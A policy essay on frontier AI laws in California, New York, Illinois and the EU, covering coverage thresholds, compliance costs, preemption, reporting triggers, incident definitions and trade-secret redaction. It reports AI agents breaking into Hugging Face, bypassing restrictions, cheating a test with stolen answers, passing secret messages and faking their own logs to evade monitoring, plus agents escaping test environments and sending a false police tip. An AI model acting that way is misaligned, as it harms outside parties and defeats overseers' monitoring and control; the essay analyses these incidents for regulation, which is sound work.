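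None of these numbers measures what a frontier developer spends on a year of reports. A legislature's fiscal analysis usually wouldn't measure it either, because it estimates what a bill will cost the state. To measure it, developers would have to record time spent on reports separately from time spent on tests.

However, a rough cost estimate is enough to show who needs an exemption, because the burden depends so heavily on the firm's size. A program costing $4 million a year would take 20 percent of revenue at a firm with $20 million in annual revenue, 0.8 percent at one with $500 million, and less than 0.01 percent at one with $68 billion. The largest firm would have more models to report on, but even if it spent 25 times as much, the cost would be about 0.15 percent of its revenue. Even if the program cost only $1 million, it would take 5 percent of the smallest firm's revenue.

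### Compute, spending and revenue

*AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (Center for Data Innovation, 2026) points out that fairly harmless models face unnecessary regulation if legislators define frontier models too broadly. If the definition is too narrow, dangerous models escape regulation. Legislators have tried defining frontier models by three measures: the number of computing operations used in training, the money spent on training, and the developer's revenue.

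With a compute threshold, a developer can usually tell before training begins whether the law will apply, but developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* estimates that the efficiency of training methods often doubles every 16 months. At that rate, a capability that takes 10^26 operations to train today will take a tenth as many in about 53 months (16 × log₂(10) ≈ 53). California's threshold would by then exempt models as capable as the ones it was written for, while still covering older, less efficient ones.

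The EU's lower threshold would reach the same point those 53 months later, but it covers more models in the meantime. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, cites a count by the research group Epoch AI. In May 2026 Epoch listed three models above 10^26 operations (xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4 and OpenAI's GPT-4.5) and around fifteen between 10^25 and 10^26. CSIS concludes that SB 53 would in practice cover only xAI and OpenAI. The law probably covers more companies, since Epoch's figures are estimates made from outside the developers and the statute also counts later rounds of training and models still in training. This uncertainty makes it hard for the public to tell which companies have failed to publish a document that the law requires.

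Spending thresholds have different problems. SB 1047 would have covered models that used more than 10^26 operations and cost at least $100 million in compute. A bill pending in Michigan, HB 4668, has no operations threshold and would cover any developer that spent $100 million on computing in a year and $5 million on a single model. CSIS thinks the $5 million figure was aimed at DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model with a purported cost of only $6 million. But the hundreds of experiments before the final training run apparently cost much more, so whether a firm meets the threshold may depend on which experiments its accountants include. As computing gets cheaper, the same training run could also fall below the threshold in later years.

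Revenue measures the ability to pay, which is what matters in the 20 percent example, but it is a poor measure of danger. A start-up with $2 billion from investors and no product has no revenue, so it could train as large a model as anyone and still escape most of SB 53. The law uses revenue from the previous calendar year, so a firm that passes $500 million during 2027 doesn't become a large developer until 2028. But a rich company can't avoid the law by putting its lab in a small subsidiary, because the revenue of affiliates counts.

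No threshold deals well with foreign firms. In *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, Lehane (2025), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, told Newsom that companies operating in China were unlikely to obey American state laws. He may well be right, because if a developer publishes a model's weights from abroad, people in California can download them even if the developer has no staff or assets that the state could reach.

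SB 53's coverage changed several times. The July 8, 2025 version covered anyone who had trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, whatever their revenue, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis (2025). It let the Attorney General redefine the covered group by regulation, but required them to consider, among other things, how easily a developer could tell whether the law applied and whether outsiders could verify the answer. If smaller or less advanced developers turned out to pose a substantial catastrophic risk, the Attorney General had to propose a remedy to the legislature and could not add those developers without a new statute.

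The committee then proposed a revenue threshold of $100 million "to avoid over-burdening smaller startups". The final law raised it to $500 million. The legislature also dropped the Attorney General's power over the definition. Instead, the state's Department of Technology recommends changes each year, which take effect only if the legislature enacts them. Companies can therefore predict fairly well whether the law will cover them, but California can't correct a mistake quickly. The EU's AI Office can designate a model below 10^25 operations as posing systemic risk on its own authority.

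When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he objected that smaller, specialized models might prove "equally or even more dangerous" than the ones it covered. The bill he signed a year later kept the same compute threshold and added one for revenue. It requires much less of the firms it covers, so a badly set threshold does less harm to them, but the risk he described from smaller models remains just as large.

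A paper from the Carnegie Endowment (2025) suggests covering companies rather than models, as American regulators do with banks and insurers. The rules would then apply to everything a large developer builds, including small and unreleased models. SB 53's revenue threshold partly takes this approach. It suits reporting fairly well, since security and testing depend on the company as much as on the model, but it would miss a small firm with a dangerous model. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) lists the choice of which companies to cover among the decisions California still faces in implementing SB 53.

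### One report for several governments

Compliance cost depends more on how much the laws differ than on how many there are. Suppose a developer spends $500,000 a year writing reports for one state. Each further state adds $20,000 if it uses the same definitions and $100,000 if it uses its own. Reporting to ten states with ten sets of definitions would then cost $1.4 million a year, while reporting to fifty states with one shared set would cost $1.48 million.

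The states with frontier AI laws have so far moved toward a single definition of what those laws cover. Before New York amended its RAISE Act, the Reason Foundation warned that the act covered models based on training cost, with a threshold as low as $5 million for some smaller models, while California used compute and revenue. New York has since adopted California's thresholds, as has Illinois. The GW Regulatory Studies Center expects many developers to follow the strictest common standard everywhere. If they do, a framework detailed enough for New York could also serve in California. The EU's version is longer, but a developer could write it first and shorten it for the public.

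Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute (AEI) told Reason that any comprehensive AI regulation in California would probably become the national standard, because so many AI companies are based there and the market is so large. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute objected in the same article that a state's experiment stops being one when its effects spread across the country. His objection is fair as a complaint about who gets to decide, but weaker as a complaint about cost, since a developer that follows one state's rules everywhere has only one set of rules to follow.

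Governments can also accept each other's reports. SB 53, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, lets California's Office of Emergency Services designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose rules for reporting critical safety incidents are at least substantially equivalent to the state's. A developer that tells the office it intends to follow the federal rules complies with California's as long as it meets them, even if they don't require a report to California. If it breaks the federal rules, it also violates California law, so even otherwise voluntary federal guidance becomes binding on a developer that chooses this route. The office must withdraw the designation if the federal rules no longer qualify.

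The clause is sensible but narrow. It applies to incident reports, which should be rare, and leaves out the frameworks and model reports, which probably require most of the writing. It also covers only federal rules, so California can't use it to accept a report written for Illinois or the European Commission.

Lehane's 2025 letter for OpenAI had asked California to go much further and treat a developer as compliant if it signed the EU's Code of Practice or made a safety agreement with a federal agency such as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for national security risks. This would have eliminated almost all the duplicate work, but also much of what the public gets from SB 53, because EU reports go mainly to the AI Office and an agreement with CAISI need not produce any public document. A narrower rule could let a developer submit its EU report in California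 as long as it published the parts SB 53 requires.

### Preemption

Federal preemption would go further. Congress would override the state laws and replace them with one national rule, or with none. Writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) argues in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* that a federal framework must override state laws because experience with other digital technologies has shown a patchwork to be "costly, confusing, and self-defeating". OpenAI (2025) similarly warned in August 2025 that a patchwork of state rules could slow innovation without improving safety. According to UC Davis Graduate School of Management's *Trump's Proposed National AI Framework Faces Uphill Battle*, President Trump claimed in his December 2025 executive order that 50 different regimes would be hardest on start-ups.

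The argument about start-ups hardly applies to the frontier laws, which spare smaller firms most of their duties, though it is a good argument against some other AI laws, such as the rules for hiring tools. For the firms the frontier laws cover, preemption would save only the cost of duplication. In the hypothetical budget, that is at most $300,000, which is 7.5 percent of the cost of the full program and about a quarter of what the mandate adds for a firm that already tests and publishes. Part of that sum pays for the EU report, which Congress can't abolish.

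Preemption could also make a weak rule hard to change. Americans for Responsible Innovation considers SB 53 a good first step but a poor national standard, because it doesn't verify what companies report, set a minimum level of safety or provide for emergencies. California's legislature passes hundreds of substantial bills a year and can fix a definition fairly quickly, whereas Congress may take years even when its members broadly agree. The group therefore wants any federal law to let an agency change which firms are covered and what they must report. Its later document, *The path for federal frontier AI governance*, accepts narrow preemption, but only as part of a strong federal law.

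Two attempts in Congress to preempt state AI laws had failed by spring 2026, according to Hayden's *Patchwork or Consensus* (2026). In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft called the Great American AI Act, which would override state laws on the development of AI models for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). In exchange, developers would have a federal duty, with incident reports and audits supervised by CAISI. The sponsors argued that "risks from AI don't stop at state lines" (Haug Partners, *AI Regulation in Development*), which is a better reason for a federal law than the cost of paperwork. A safety group replied that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

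The time limit answers part of the objection about freezing a weak rule, since states could legislate again after three years if the federal law proved too weak. But until then they couldn't try anything better, and the present laws owe much to such experiments. Illinois, for instance, added the independent audits that California had considered and dropped.

By then OpenAI had come to favor letting the states legislate first. In its June 2026 blueprint for a federal law, which Khan (2026) annotates in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, the company proposed a "reverse federalism" in which Congress would codify what the states had already enacted. Nathan Calvin, who has followed OpenAI's lobbying on SB 53, commented that this "seems kinda like normal federalism to me". Under this approach, developers would get most of the savings as soon as the states agreed, without waiting for Congress.

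### Whether the rules protect OpenAI

On August 21, 2026, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had lobbied against the year before. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, the proposed changes would require developers to monitor models during training and testing for attempts to get past another organization's security and reach its confidential information. Developers would also need stronger cybersecurity throughout development. The break-in at Hugging Face a month earlier had not triggered the existing law.

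Darren Kimura, who runs AI Squared, a company that specializes in AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the new duties might create a "moat" around OpenAI, because they would require more staff, technology, policies and committees, which a newer company would find harder to afford. A firm like his might well gain from a monitoring requirement, which makes his warning more credible. But he also thought that the protections might be necessary: "Both of those statements can exist at the same time." OpenAI had made the same argument about small firms in its 2025 letter, when it asked California to exempt them from requirements that larger companies were "in a better position to bear".

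Kimura's warning depends on the law being extended to more companies, and OpenAI has not asked for a lower revenue threshold in its later statements. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) wrote that safety requirements should apply to a "handful of well-resourced laboratories" and should avoid "entrenching incumbents". A company trying to use the law against start-ups would more likely want it to cover them. Smaller frontier developers already have some duties, though, so the wording of any amendment would matter to them.

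The burden on smaller developers also depends on whether a cost is fixed or grows with the computing budget. Monitoring that takes 2 percent of that budget would cost $100 million for a developer that spends $5 billion on computing and $4 million for one that spends $200 million. A security team that costs $20 million regardless of the developer's size would take 0.4 percent of the larger budget and 10 percent of the smaller. OpenAI's request involves both kinds of cost, since the company said its safeguards needed "meaningful compute" as well as engineering. A regulator could reduce the disadvantage to smaller developers by letting them share monitoring tools or buy them from outside firms.

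OpenAI could more plausibly gain an advantage over its large rivals. It had already begun paying for monitoring after its models escaped, so a legal duty would cost it little extra while forcing slower competitors to catch up. The public would also benefit if the monitoring works, because careful developers would no longer lose ground to careless ones. A Google DeepMind employee who doubted that companies would restrain themselves asked Business Insider, "Do you think xAI would ever slow down voluntarily?"

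Supporters of transparency laws include people with no obvious stake in OpenAI's position. The American Enterprise Institute has long been skeptical of regulation, yet its *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey's comparison of the three state laws, calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow. A statute that prescribed particular tests would also make developers keep paying for them after they had stopped being informative, whereas SB 53 lets a developer replace an outdated test by revising its framework. OpenAI's monitoring proposal would move the law slightly back toward prescription. Under the present revenue threshold, the burden would fall mostly on firms that can bear it, but if California later extended the duty to firms with $20 million in revenue, Kimura would probably be proved right.

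## When a report is due and what triggers it

SB 53 requires developers to report when they release a model, on scheduled dates, and after a serious incident. These reports contain different information and can arrive months apart.

Suppose a developer's engineers start using a powerful new model on January 10. On February 1 the model evades the company's monitoring, and the engineers discover this on February 20. The company releases the model on June 1. If a report is due at release, it comes 142 days after the model's first use. If reports are due quarterly, one comes on March 31, after 80 days. California's 15-day deadline for incidents would require a report by March 7, but only if the evasion qualifies as an incident under the law.

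| Trigger | What the report contains | Date in the example | Pressure on the writers |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Release** | Tests and safeguards of one finished model | June 1 | The launch waits for the report, so managers want it quickly |
| **Fixed date** | Risks from the models in use at the company, including unreleased ones | March 31 | Predictable, but a quiet quarter invites boilerplate |
| **Incident** | One failure and its causes, so far as anyone knows them | March 7 (15 days) or February 23 (72 hours) | The people who understand the failure may still be containing it |

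### The case against waiting for release

Requiring a report at release is convenient because developers already test their models and publish a model card then, but Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, thinks the drawbacks outweigh this convenience. Companies hurry to release models, and releases are already complex. If an unfinished report can delay a release, managers will press their staff to finish on time even if the work is poor, and safety researchers will lose time they could have spent better.

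Greenblatt also believes most of the risk from AI currently comes from internal deployment. By the release date, a company's staff have very likely been using the model, and a thief could have stolen it. Reporting only at release may encourage people to think a model is harmless before then. It also leaves out models that a company never releases, which matters most when its private models are far ahead of its public ones. A company could avoid reporting on its best model by never releasing it.

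METR reached a similar view by comparing AI with other products. Carmakers crash-test a car before they sell it because the main danger is to the customer. An AI model can endanger the public before it has any customers. Thieves could steal it, employees could misuse it in secret, and a model pursuing unintended goals could sabotage research or copy itself to hardware outside the company. Withdrawing a model from sale stops customers from misusing it but doesn't stop a thief from stealing the weights. METR therefore wants developers to test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use at the latest, to forecast what their next models will be able to do, and to disclose how they manage models the public can't see. It would keep pre-release testing, which it considers probably necessary but not sufficient.

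The Hugging Face break-in supports both arguments, since one of the models responsible was unreleased and OpenAI was still testing it.

### Quarterly reports and their delays

Greenblatt would prefer quarterly reports. His second choice is to let a company publish within a set period after release, such as a month, which in the example would give the writers until July 1. This would relieve the rush, but the report would come even later and would still miss unreleased models. He suggests a separate rule for those. If a private model is clearly more capable than anything the company has released, and its staff have used it for longer than a set period, the company would have to cover it in the next quarterly report. He would accept a further delay of a few months so that reports don't reveal upcoming products.

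But a scheduled report can arrive after the risk has begun. The engineers in the example had used their model for 80 days before the March report. Greenblatt concedes the point, but he thinks that making internal deployment the trigger would worsen the rush, meet stronger resistance from companies, and get complicated as they train and deploy models in more complex ways.

He answers that a report on one model is also evidence about the next. This works if progress is fairly gradual and a company's safeguards have a margin, ideally one large enough to cover any model it might reasonably train in the following six months. If AI began to speed up AI research, the margin would shrink and companies would have to report more often.

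The reporting interval and any delay in disclosure both use up the six-month margin. A model that goes into use the day after a quarterly report goes unreported for three months. If the company may withhold the information for another three months, no margin is left. If progress doubled in speed, safeguards built for six months of progress would last only three months, which is the length of the quarterly interval alone. Greenblatt's proposal therefore probably needs either a short delay or a longer margin than he asks for.

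Even so, periodic reports could have helped in the summer of 2026. OpenAI has acknowledged that it detected irregular activity in May, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. A candid summary on June 30 would have reached the state 16 days before Hugging Face announced the break-in. SB 53 requires periodic summaries on internal use, but only of assessments the developer has made.

The EU Code sets requirements both at release and at earlier checkpoints. Signatories must send the AI Office a model report before they put a model on the market, according to BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The Code's text on the Future of Life Institute's website also commits them to lighter tests, which they may automate, at points they choose and justify in advance. These points can depend on time, training compute, or who has access to the model. Signatories must also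 estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest level of risk their models have reached so far, which is close to the forecasting METR wants. Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that the EU AI Act may also cover models that are never released to the public.

### Whether the July break-in was reportable

California's legislature expected incident reports to give early warning. The findings in *California SB 53* (2025) call timely reports essential for informing the authorities of "ongoing and emerging risks". The statute's definition of a critical safety incident is much narrower than that. New York and Illinois use the same definition, which has four categories:

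- unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, or changes to them or theft of them, resulting in death or bodily injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about;
- loss of control of a frontier model, causing death or bodily injury;
- a model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behavior, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

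Only the deception category can apply before anyone has suffered harm. If spies copied a model's weights but hadn't yet used them, the developer normally wouldn't have to report the theft. Arnold and Llerena object that a government is likely to hear about a disaster on this scale even without a reporting law.

Nobody was hurt at Hugging Face, so Arnold and Llerena tested the break-in against the deception category. They thought it was arguable either way whether the agents had been deceptive. The agents had bypassed OpenAI's restrictions and tried to pass its test with stolen answers, but they might have been using every available means to solve the task, and in July outsiders didn't know whether they had tried to hide what they did. According to Mission Local, METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, reported in late August that the agents had left each other secret messages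 and faked parts of their own activity logs. This makes the evidence of deception stronger, since faking a log is a fairly direct way to subvert monitoring.

The exception for evaluations probably doesn't apply. OpenAI's agents were taking an evaluation, but OpenAI had designed it to measure hacking on set tasks in a closed environment, not to see whether the agents would attack a real company. This conclusion depends on the exception's exact wording. Mission Local describes the law more loosely, as limited to incidents that happen "outside of an evaluation", which would exempt any accident during a test.

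Catastrophic risk is the hardest element to satisfy. The break-in injured nobody and did limited financial damage, far below 50 deaths or $1 billion. Autonomous hacking ability makes a model potentially more dangerous, but so do most improvements in capability, as Arnold and Llerena point out. But this category depends on what an incident demonstrates about future risk, and the fact that some 700 agents joined the attack is at least some evidence of an increase. The statute gives no way to measure the increase, so a lawyer could defend either answer on whether the incident meets this element. If a developer's estimate of the yearly chance of catastrophe rose from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000, for example, the risk would have doubled and would still be tiny.

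All three elements must hold at once, so even moderate doubt about each makes it quite doubtful that all of them do. If each had a 70 percent chance of holding, independently of the others, the chance that all three did would be 0.7³, or about 34 percent. The developer would often have to investigate to find out whether they held. Arnold and Llerena's best objection is that a reporting rule exists to produce this information, so it should not require anyone to have it first.

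California officials decided that the law didn't apply. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, told an Assembly hearing on August 10 that the break-in "did not meet the threshold". A spokesperson for the office later told Mission Local that the legislature had not meant SB 53 to cover every breach involving an AI company. METR and Redwood published their findings about two weeks after the hearing, but the faked logs mainly strengthen the evidence of deception, so the state could still have reached the same answer on catastrophic risk. Senator Wiener believes that the vetoed SB 1047 would have covered the incident.

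Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*, conclude that no AI breakout so far has clearly met the definition of a reportable incident. The New York and Illinois laws will shorten the reporting deadline in January but won't widen that definition, so they would not have changed that result.

OpenAI reported the Hugging Face break-in to the EU's AI Office, though commentators disagree about whether it had to. The AI Act defines a serious incident as one involving death or injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of fundamental rights or serious harm to property. Fischer and Presta think this definition arguably leaves out the break-in. The European Commission's guidance includes cybersecurity breaches but isn't binding. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, consider the break-in reportable but warn that future incidents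 may not be. The AI Office judged OpenAI's report insufficient and opened an investigation. By late November the Commission was also questioning Anthropic about safety incidents, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

### How high to set the bar

Lowering the threshold for reporting catches more dangerous events but also brings in more reports of harmless ones. Suppose that developers see 1,000 unusual events a year, of which ten are dangerous. A high threshold might produce only two reports, both about dangerous events, while a low one might produce reports on all ten and on 400 harmless events. If an official needed two days to read and follow up each report, the 410 reports would occupy nearly four people full time, and only one report in 41 would be about a dangerous event.

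A report could also help a plaintiff or a prosecutor build a case against the developer, because it describes what failed and when the company knew. The EU Code offers some reassurance with a recital that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. In *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the law firm group act legal compares this to the rule for data breaches, where a notice doesn't automatically lead to sanctions, but doubts whether the principle will hold in practice.

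A low reporting threshold also requires a rule for counting incidents. In October Anthropic disclosed that a model it was testing had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website after the practice version of the form failed to load. These could count as 20 incidents or as one. The 17 actions that AISI attributed to Anthropic's model raise the same problem.

Federal agencies have since written a broader definition. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes voluntary guidance that the National Institute of Standards and Technology and two security agencies published in October. The guidance defines a "control incident" as an event in which an AI agent takes significant, uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator has set. An event can qualify even if it affects nobody outside the company, but the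 guidance excludes events caused mainly by an attacker's instructions. It also defines a *near miss* as an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident without becoming one.

The Hugging Face break-in would almost certainly count as a control incident, and the visa applications probably would too. The definition requires neither deception nor a higher risk of catastrophe, so it avoids the two hardest questions in the state laws. What counts as "significant" is still open to argument, but an engineer could usually answer that question within a day or two. The White House's AI task force has meanwhile told developers that they must disclose incidents immediately, and in mid-October it assigned a defense official to design the disclosure process.

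Near misses are worth reporting because they are more common than accidents and show which safeguards keep failing. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from September 2026, recommends requiring these reports and covering incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. It would reserve independent investigations for sufficiently serious cases and suggests piloting a safe harbor for firms that report early and candidly.

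Arnold and Llerena suggest setting a lower threshold for reports that take less work. If a report takes an hour to write, the law can require one for any event that is unexpected, reveals advanced ability in a dangerous field or exposes a safety failure. The narrow categories in today's laws could then trigger longer reports. This would remove much of the trade-off between coverage and burden, although officials would still have to read the short reports. Developers could also combine minor events in anonymized, aggregate reports, which would reduce officials' reading and developers' legal exposure.

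### A short notice, then a full report

SB 53's 15-day reporting deadline runs from the discovery of an incident, although the California Assembly's analysis of the bill puts it at 15 days from the incident itself. A developer could therefore take two months to notice an incident and still report on time. In July, an Anthropic model under test sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic detected this in late September and told the department in early October, Hoefer reports, and the police complained of a delay of about two months. Even if SB 53 had covered the false tip, most of that delay would have been lawful.

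New York and Illinois start the 72-hour reporting period from a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. That should make it harder for a developer to argue that it was still analyzing the event and hadn't yet "discovered" anything, but it doesn't help if nobody is looking for incidents.

The deadlines also suit different purposes. The 24-hour rule is for emergencies, so in California the developer must tell an authority that can respond, such as the police. A report after 72 hours can still help other companies protect themselves, and after 15 days a developer may understand part of the cause. The EU's deadlines depend on the kind of harm, allowing ten days for a death but only two for disrupted infrastructure. This order seems reversed compared with the American emergency rule. Presumably the drafters thought that an attack on infrastructure might still be spreading, while it can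 take longer to establish that a model contributed to a death.

None of these deadlines allows enough time for a thorough account. OpenAI identified the agents as its own five days after Hugging Face announced the break-in. OpenAI's engineers described the hidden message board after 20 days, and METR and Redwood published their findings after about 41. OpenAI may have known a lot before it spoke publicly, but a 72-hour report would probably have contained little beyond the fact of the break-in, and a 15-day report could still have left out much of what mattered.

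If the law demands one complete report, a developer has a reason to wait until it has finished investigating. OpenAI did this even without a legal deadline. After discovering that one of its agents had breached a statistics portal of Australia's Medicare system, it waited a month to tell the government, and then emailed a general public inbox. Fischer and Presta report that OpenAI later apologized and admitted it should have shared preliminary findings before completing the investigation.

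The remedy is a short notice at once and a full report later, which Arnold and Llerena recommend when writing a detailed report would take people away from containing the problem. Cybersecurity law offers two models. A British bill, explained in the UK government's *Incident reporting*, requires a light notice within 24 hours and a fuller report after 72 hours, so that officials can offer the victim help early. In Australia, the operator of a critical service must notify the Australian Signals Directorate within 12 hours of becoming aware of an incident with a significant impact. If it does so orally, it has 84 more hours to make a written record. Both rules mainly concern organizations that have been attacked and want the government's help. An AI developer reporting a break-in by its own model has less to gain, so it may need a stricter deadline for the full report.

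The EU Code already requires reports in stages: an initial report by the deadline, updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of its resolution. California allows 15 days but in effect requires only the initial notice. The developer must give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies and a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and must say whether internal use was involved. A developer that learns more may amend the report but doesn't have to.

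A later report also depends on the evidence the developer has kept. LaRoche (2026) points out in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* that the state laws don't specify what investigation must follow an incident or what records the developer must preserve. The October federal guidance recommends tamper-resistant logs, a root-cause analysis and a report afterwards, but it is voluntary. Because agents have faked parts of their own logs, a legislature could reasonably require at least the tamper-resistant logs.

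### California's first count

California has not yet published figures on the incident reports it has received. Starting January 1, 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must send the legislature and the governor a yearly report with anonymized and aggregated information on them. The number of incident reports may be very small. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53 at all. If the office reads the definition as it did for Hugging Face, a low count could mean that developers had few accidents, that the law covered few of the accidents they had, or that developers failed to report the accidents it covered.

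The state's own description of the problem suggests that the definition would be a large part of the reason. A November 18 press release from the Governor of California, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), referred to "dozens of recent incidents" in which models had escaped testing environments and exploited vulnerabilities on outside platforms. It announced recommendations to expand incident reporting and wider proposals for independent testing and emergency shutdowns. A broader duty would also bring in more reports of minor incidents. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify*, by Singer and colleagues, lists how to sort incident information among the choices California must make early. The Office of Emergency Services will need people who can distinguish minor incidents, such as a misdirected visa form, from the first sign of a serious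 loss of control.

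## Trade secrets and the right to redact

California, New York and Illinois all let a developer remove passages from the public copy of a required report to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. Of these grounds, trade secrecy most directly serves the developer's commercial interest, and it covers much more than computer code.

### What counts as a trade secret

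Whether information is legally a trade secret depends on its secrecy and the commercial value that secrecy gives it, not its subject, so almost anything inside an AI company can qualify. In *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem*, Julius Hattingh (2025) lists a model's architecture, its training data, the amount of computing used to build it, research ideas and business strategies as examples.

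Knowledge that a method fails can also be a trade secret. If a developer spends $20 million finding out that a promising training method doesn't work, a rival that learned this could save most of that money, so the knowledge has value for as long as the developer keeps it secret. A procedure for testing safeguards qualifies in the same way if it finds weaknesses faster than other companies' procedures do.

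The mere fact that a model has a particular ability may also be a trade secret. If a developer has privately built a model that can design computer chips, a competitor that hears of it learns that the goal is achievable and worth funding. The trade secret claim is much weaker after release, when any customer can see what the model does. It is strongest for models used only internally, which are also the ones the public can learn least about from other sources.

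Companies in other industries have used the breadth of the test to resist publishing information. Hattingh mentions the chemicals in fracking fluid, cigarette ingredients, workplace diversity figures and the algorithms that American courts use in sentencing.

### Redacting a report under SB 53

In the failed safety test described earlier, 10 of 200 attempts got past a model's safeguards. In California, the developer can decide without anyone's approval whether to redact its method of finding those weaknesses from the model report. The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), allows redactions that are "necessary" to protect a trade secret.

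The developer must then describe the "character and justification" of the redaction in the published version, as far as it can without revealing what it is protecting. A sentence like "We have removed a description of our search method, which is a trade secret" would probably be enough. The developer must also keep the unredacted information for five years after publishing the report, but the statute doesn't require it to give that information to any agency.

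SB 53 has no procedure for contesting a redaction. Only the Attorney General can sue, so a researcher or journalist who doubts a redaction can only say so in public. A large frontier developer risks a penalty of up to $1 million if it fails to publish a "compliant document", and the Attorney General could argue in court that a report with unnecessary redactions doesn't comply. But SB 53 gives the Attorney General no special right to read the redacted text, which leaves general powers of investigation or information from an insider. The law protects employees who work on these risks if they report a violation, so the person who wrote a redacted passage could report its removal.

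The developer may redact the documents it publishes, but not the periodic summaries on internal use that it sends to the Office of Emergency Services. It writes those summaries too, however, and chooses how much detail to include.

Developers can use the same freedom in their public reports. SB 53 requires a summary of each assessment and its results, so the developer could write that it had tested the safeguards extensively and fixed the most serious weaknesses it found. The report would then omit the search method without showing that anything had been left out. A developer must justify each redaction and keep the original text, but neither duty applies to a passage it never wrote. The redaction rule therefore gives a cautious developer some reason to write vaguely instead of redacting. The main limit on doing so is the ban on materially misleading statements.

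### The New York and Illinois rules

New York's law originally gave the state more access. The version Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 required large developers to give the state's homeland security division and the Attorney General their unredacted safety protocols, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). But Hochul complained in her signing memorandum that the bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", and she had already agreed on changes with the legislature. The amendments she signed in March 2026 aligned the law with California's, according to the firm's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

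The replacement text from the New York State Senate repeats California's redaction rule almost word for word but omits the state's right to see the originals. It lets the new office in the Department of Financial Services consider further reporting requirements, including requiring developers to send it their safety frameworks. The office could perhaps ask for unredacted copies, but it would have to make a rule first, and a developer might argue that the legislature had deliberately dropped that power.

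Illinois has the same redaction rule and adds an auditor who may read the unredacted documents. The audit covers the whole section of the law that contains the redaction rule, so the auditor can report an unnecessary redaction as a breach. However, the developer may redact the audit report before publishing it, and the state receives the redacted copy. The developer could therefore black out part of the auditor's criticism of its redactions by claiming that the details are a trade secret. The law also exempts unredacted audit reports in the state's possession from public-records requests, although its audit provisions don't require developers to give the state one.

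| Law | How long the developer keeps the original | Outsiders with a right to read the original |
|---|---|---|
| **California** | Five years | None |
| **New York, as first signed** | Five years | Homeland security division; Attorney General |
| **New York, as amended** | Five years | None, unless the new office makes a rule |
| **Illinois** | Five years; for the audit report, as long as the model is deployed plus five years | The auditor |

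Private parties can't sue over redactions in New York or Illinois either. New York's statute says it creates no private right of action, and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) reads the Illinois law the same way.

### Hattingh's two objections

Two weeks before Newsom signed SB 53, Hattingh, a doctoral candidate at Yale Law School, published his criticism of draft bills in California, New York, Illinois and Michigan. He accepted that AI companies have valuable secrets which the law should protect, but he objected that the drafts settled every conflict between secrecy and public information in favor of secrecy.

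His first objection is that a developer may lawfully hide facts that the public needs to judge a model's safety. He imagines a new and very efficient test that a competitor could copy as soon as it knew the basic idea. The developer could redact the whole procedure and still comply fully. Readers would learn that the model had passed a test, but not whether the test was hard. Legislators also can't easily list the important details in advance, because outside researchers sometimes need databases or model weights to assess a risk, and those are among a company's most valuable secrets.

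The second objection is that developers can redact passages by making trade secret claims that wouldn't survive a challenge. Usually only a court can settle whether something is a trade secret, and until one does, the company gains by assuming that it is. Suppose publishing an embarrassing passage would cost a developer $200,000 in lost sales, and the trade secret claim is weak. Even if the state always imposed the maximum penalty of $1 million, the developer could expect to save money by redacting as long as the chance of being sued and losing was below 20 percent. If no official reads the unredacted original, the chance is probably far lower.

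Hattingh proposed a remedy for each problem. The first would bar a developer from redacting a trade secret that the public needs in order to be reasonably informed about catastrophic risks or how the developer manages them. The developer could still redact the passage on security grounds, and the law could exempt model weights altogether. Such an exception to trade-secret protection has some precedent. California denies that protection to certain health and safety data under its Public Resources Code, and Pennsylvania's rules on storage tanks can require a company to disclose a trade secret that bears on public health.

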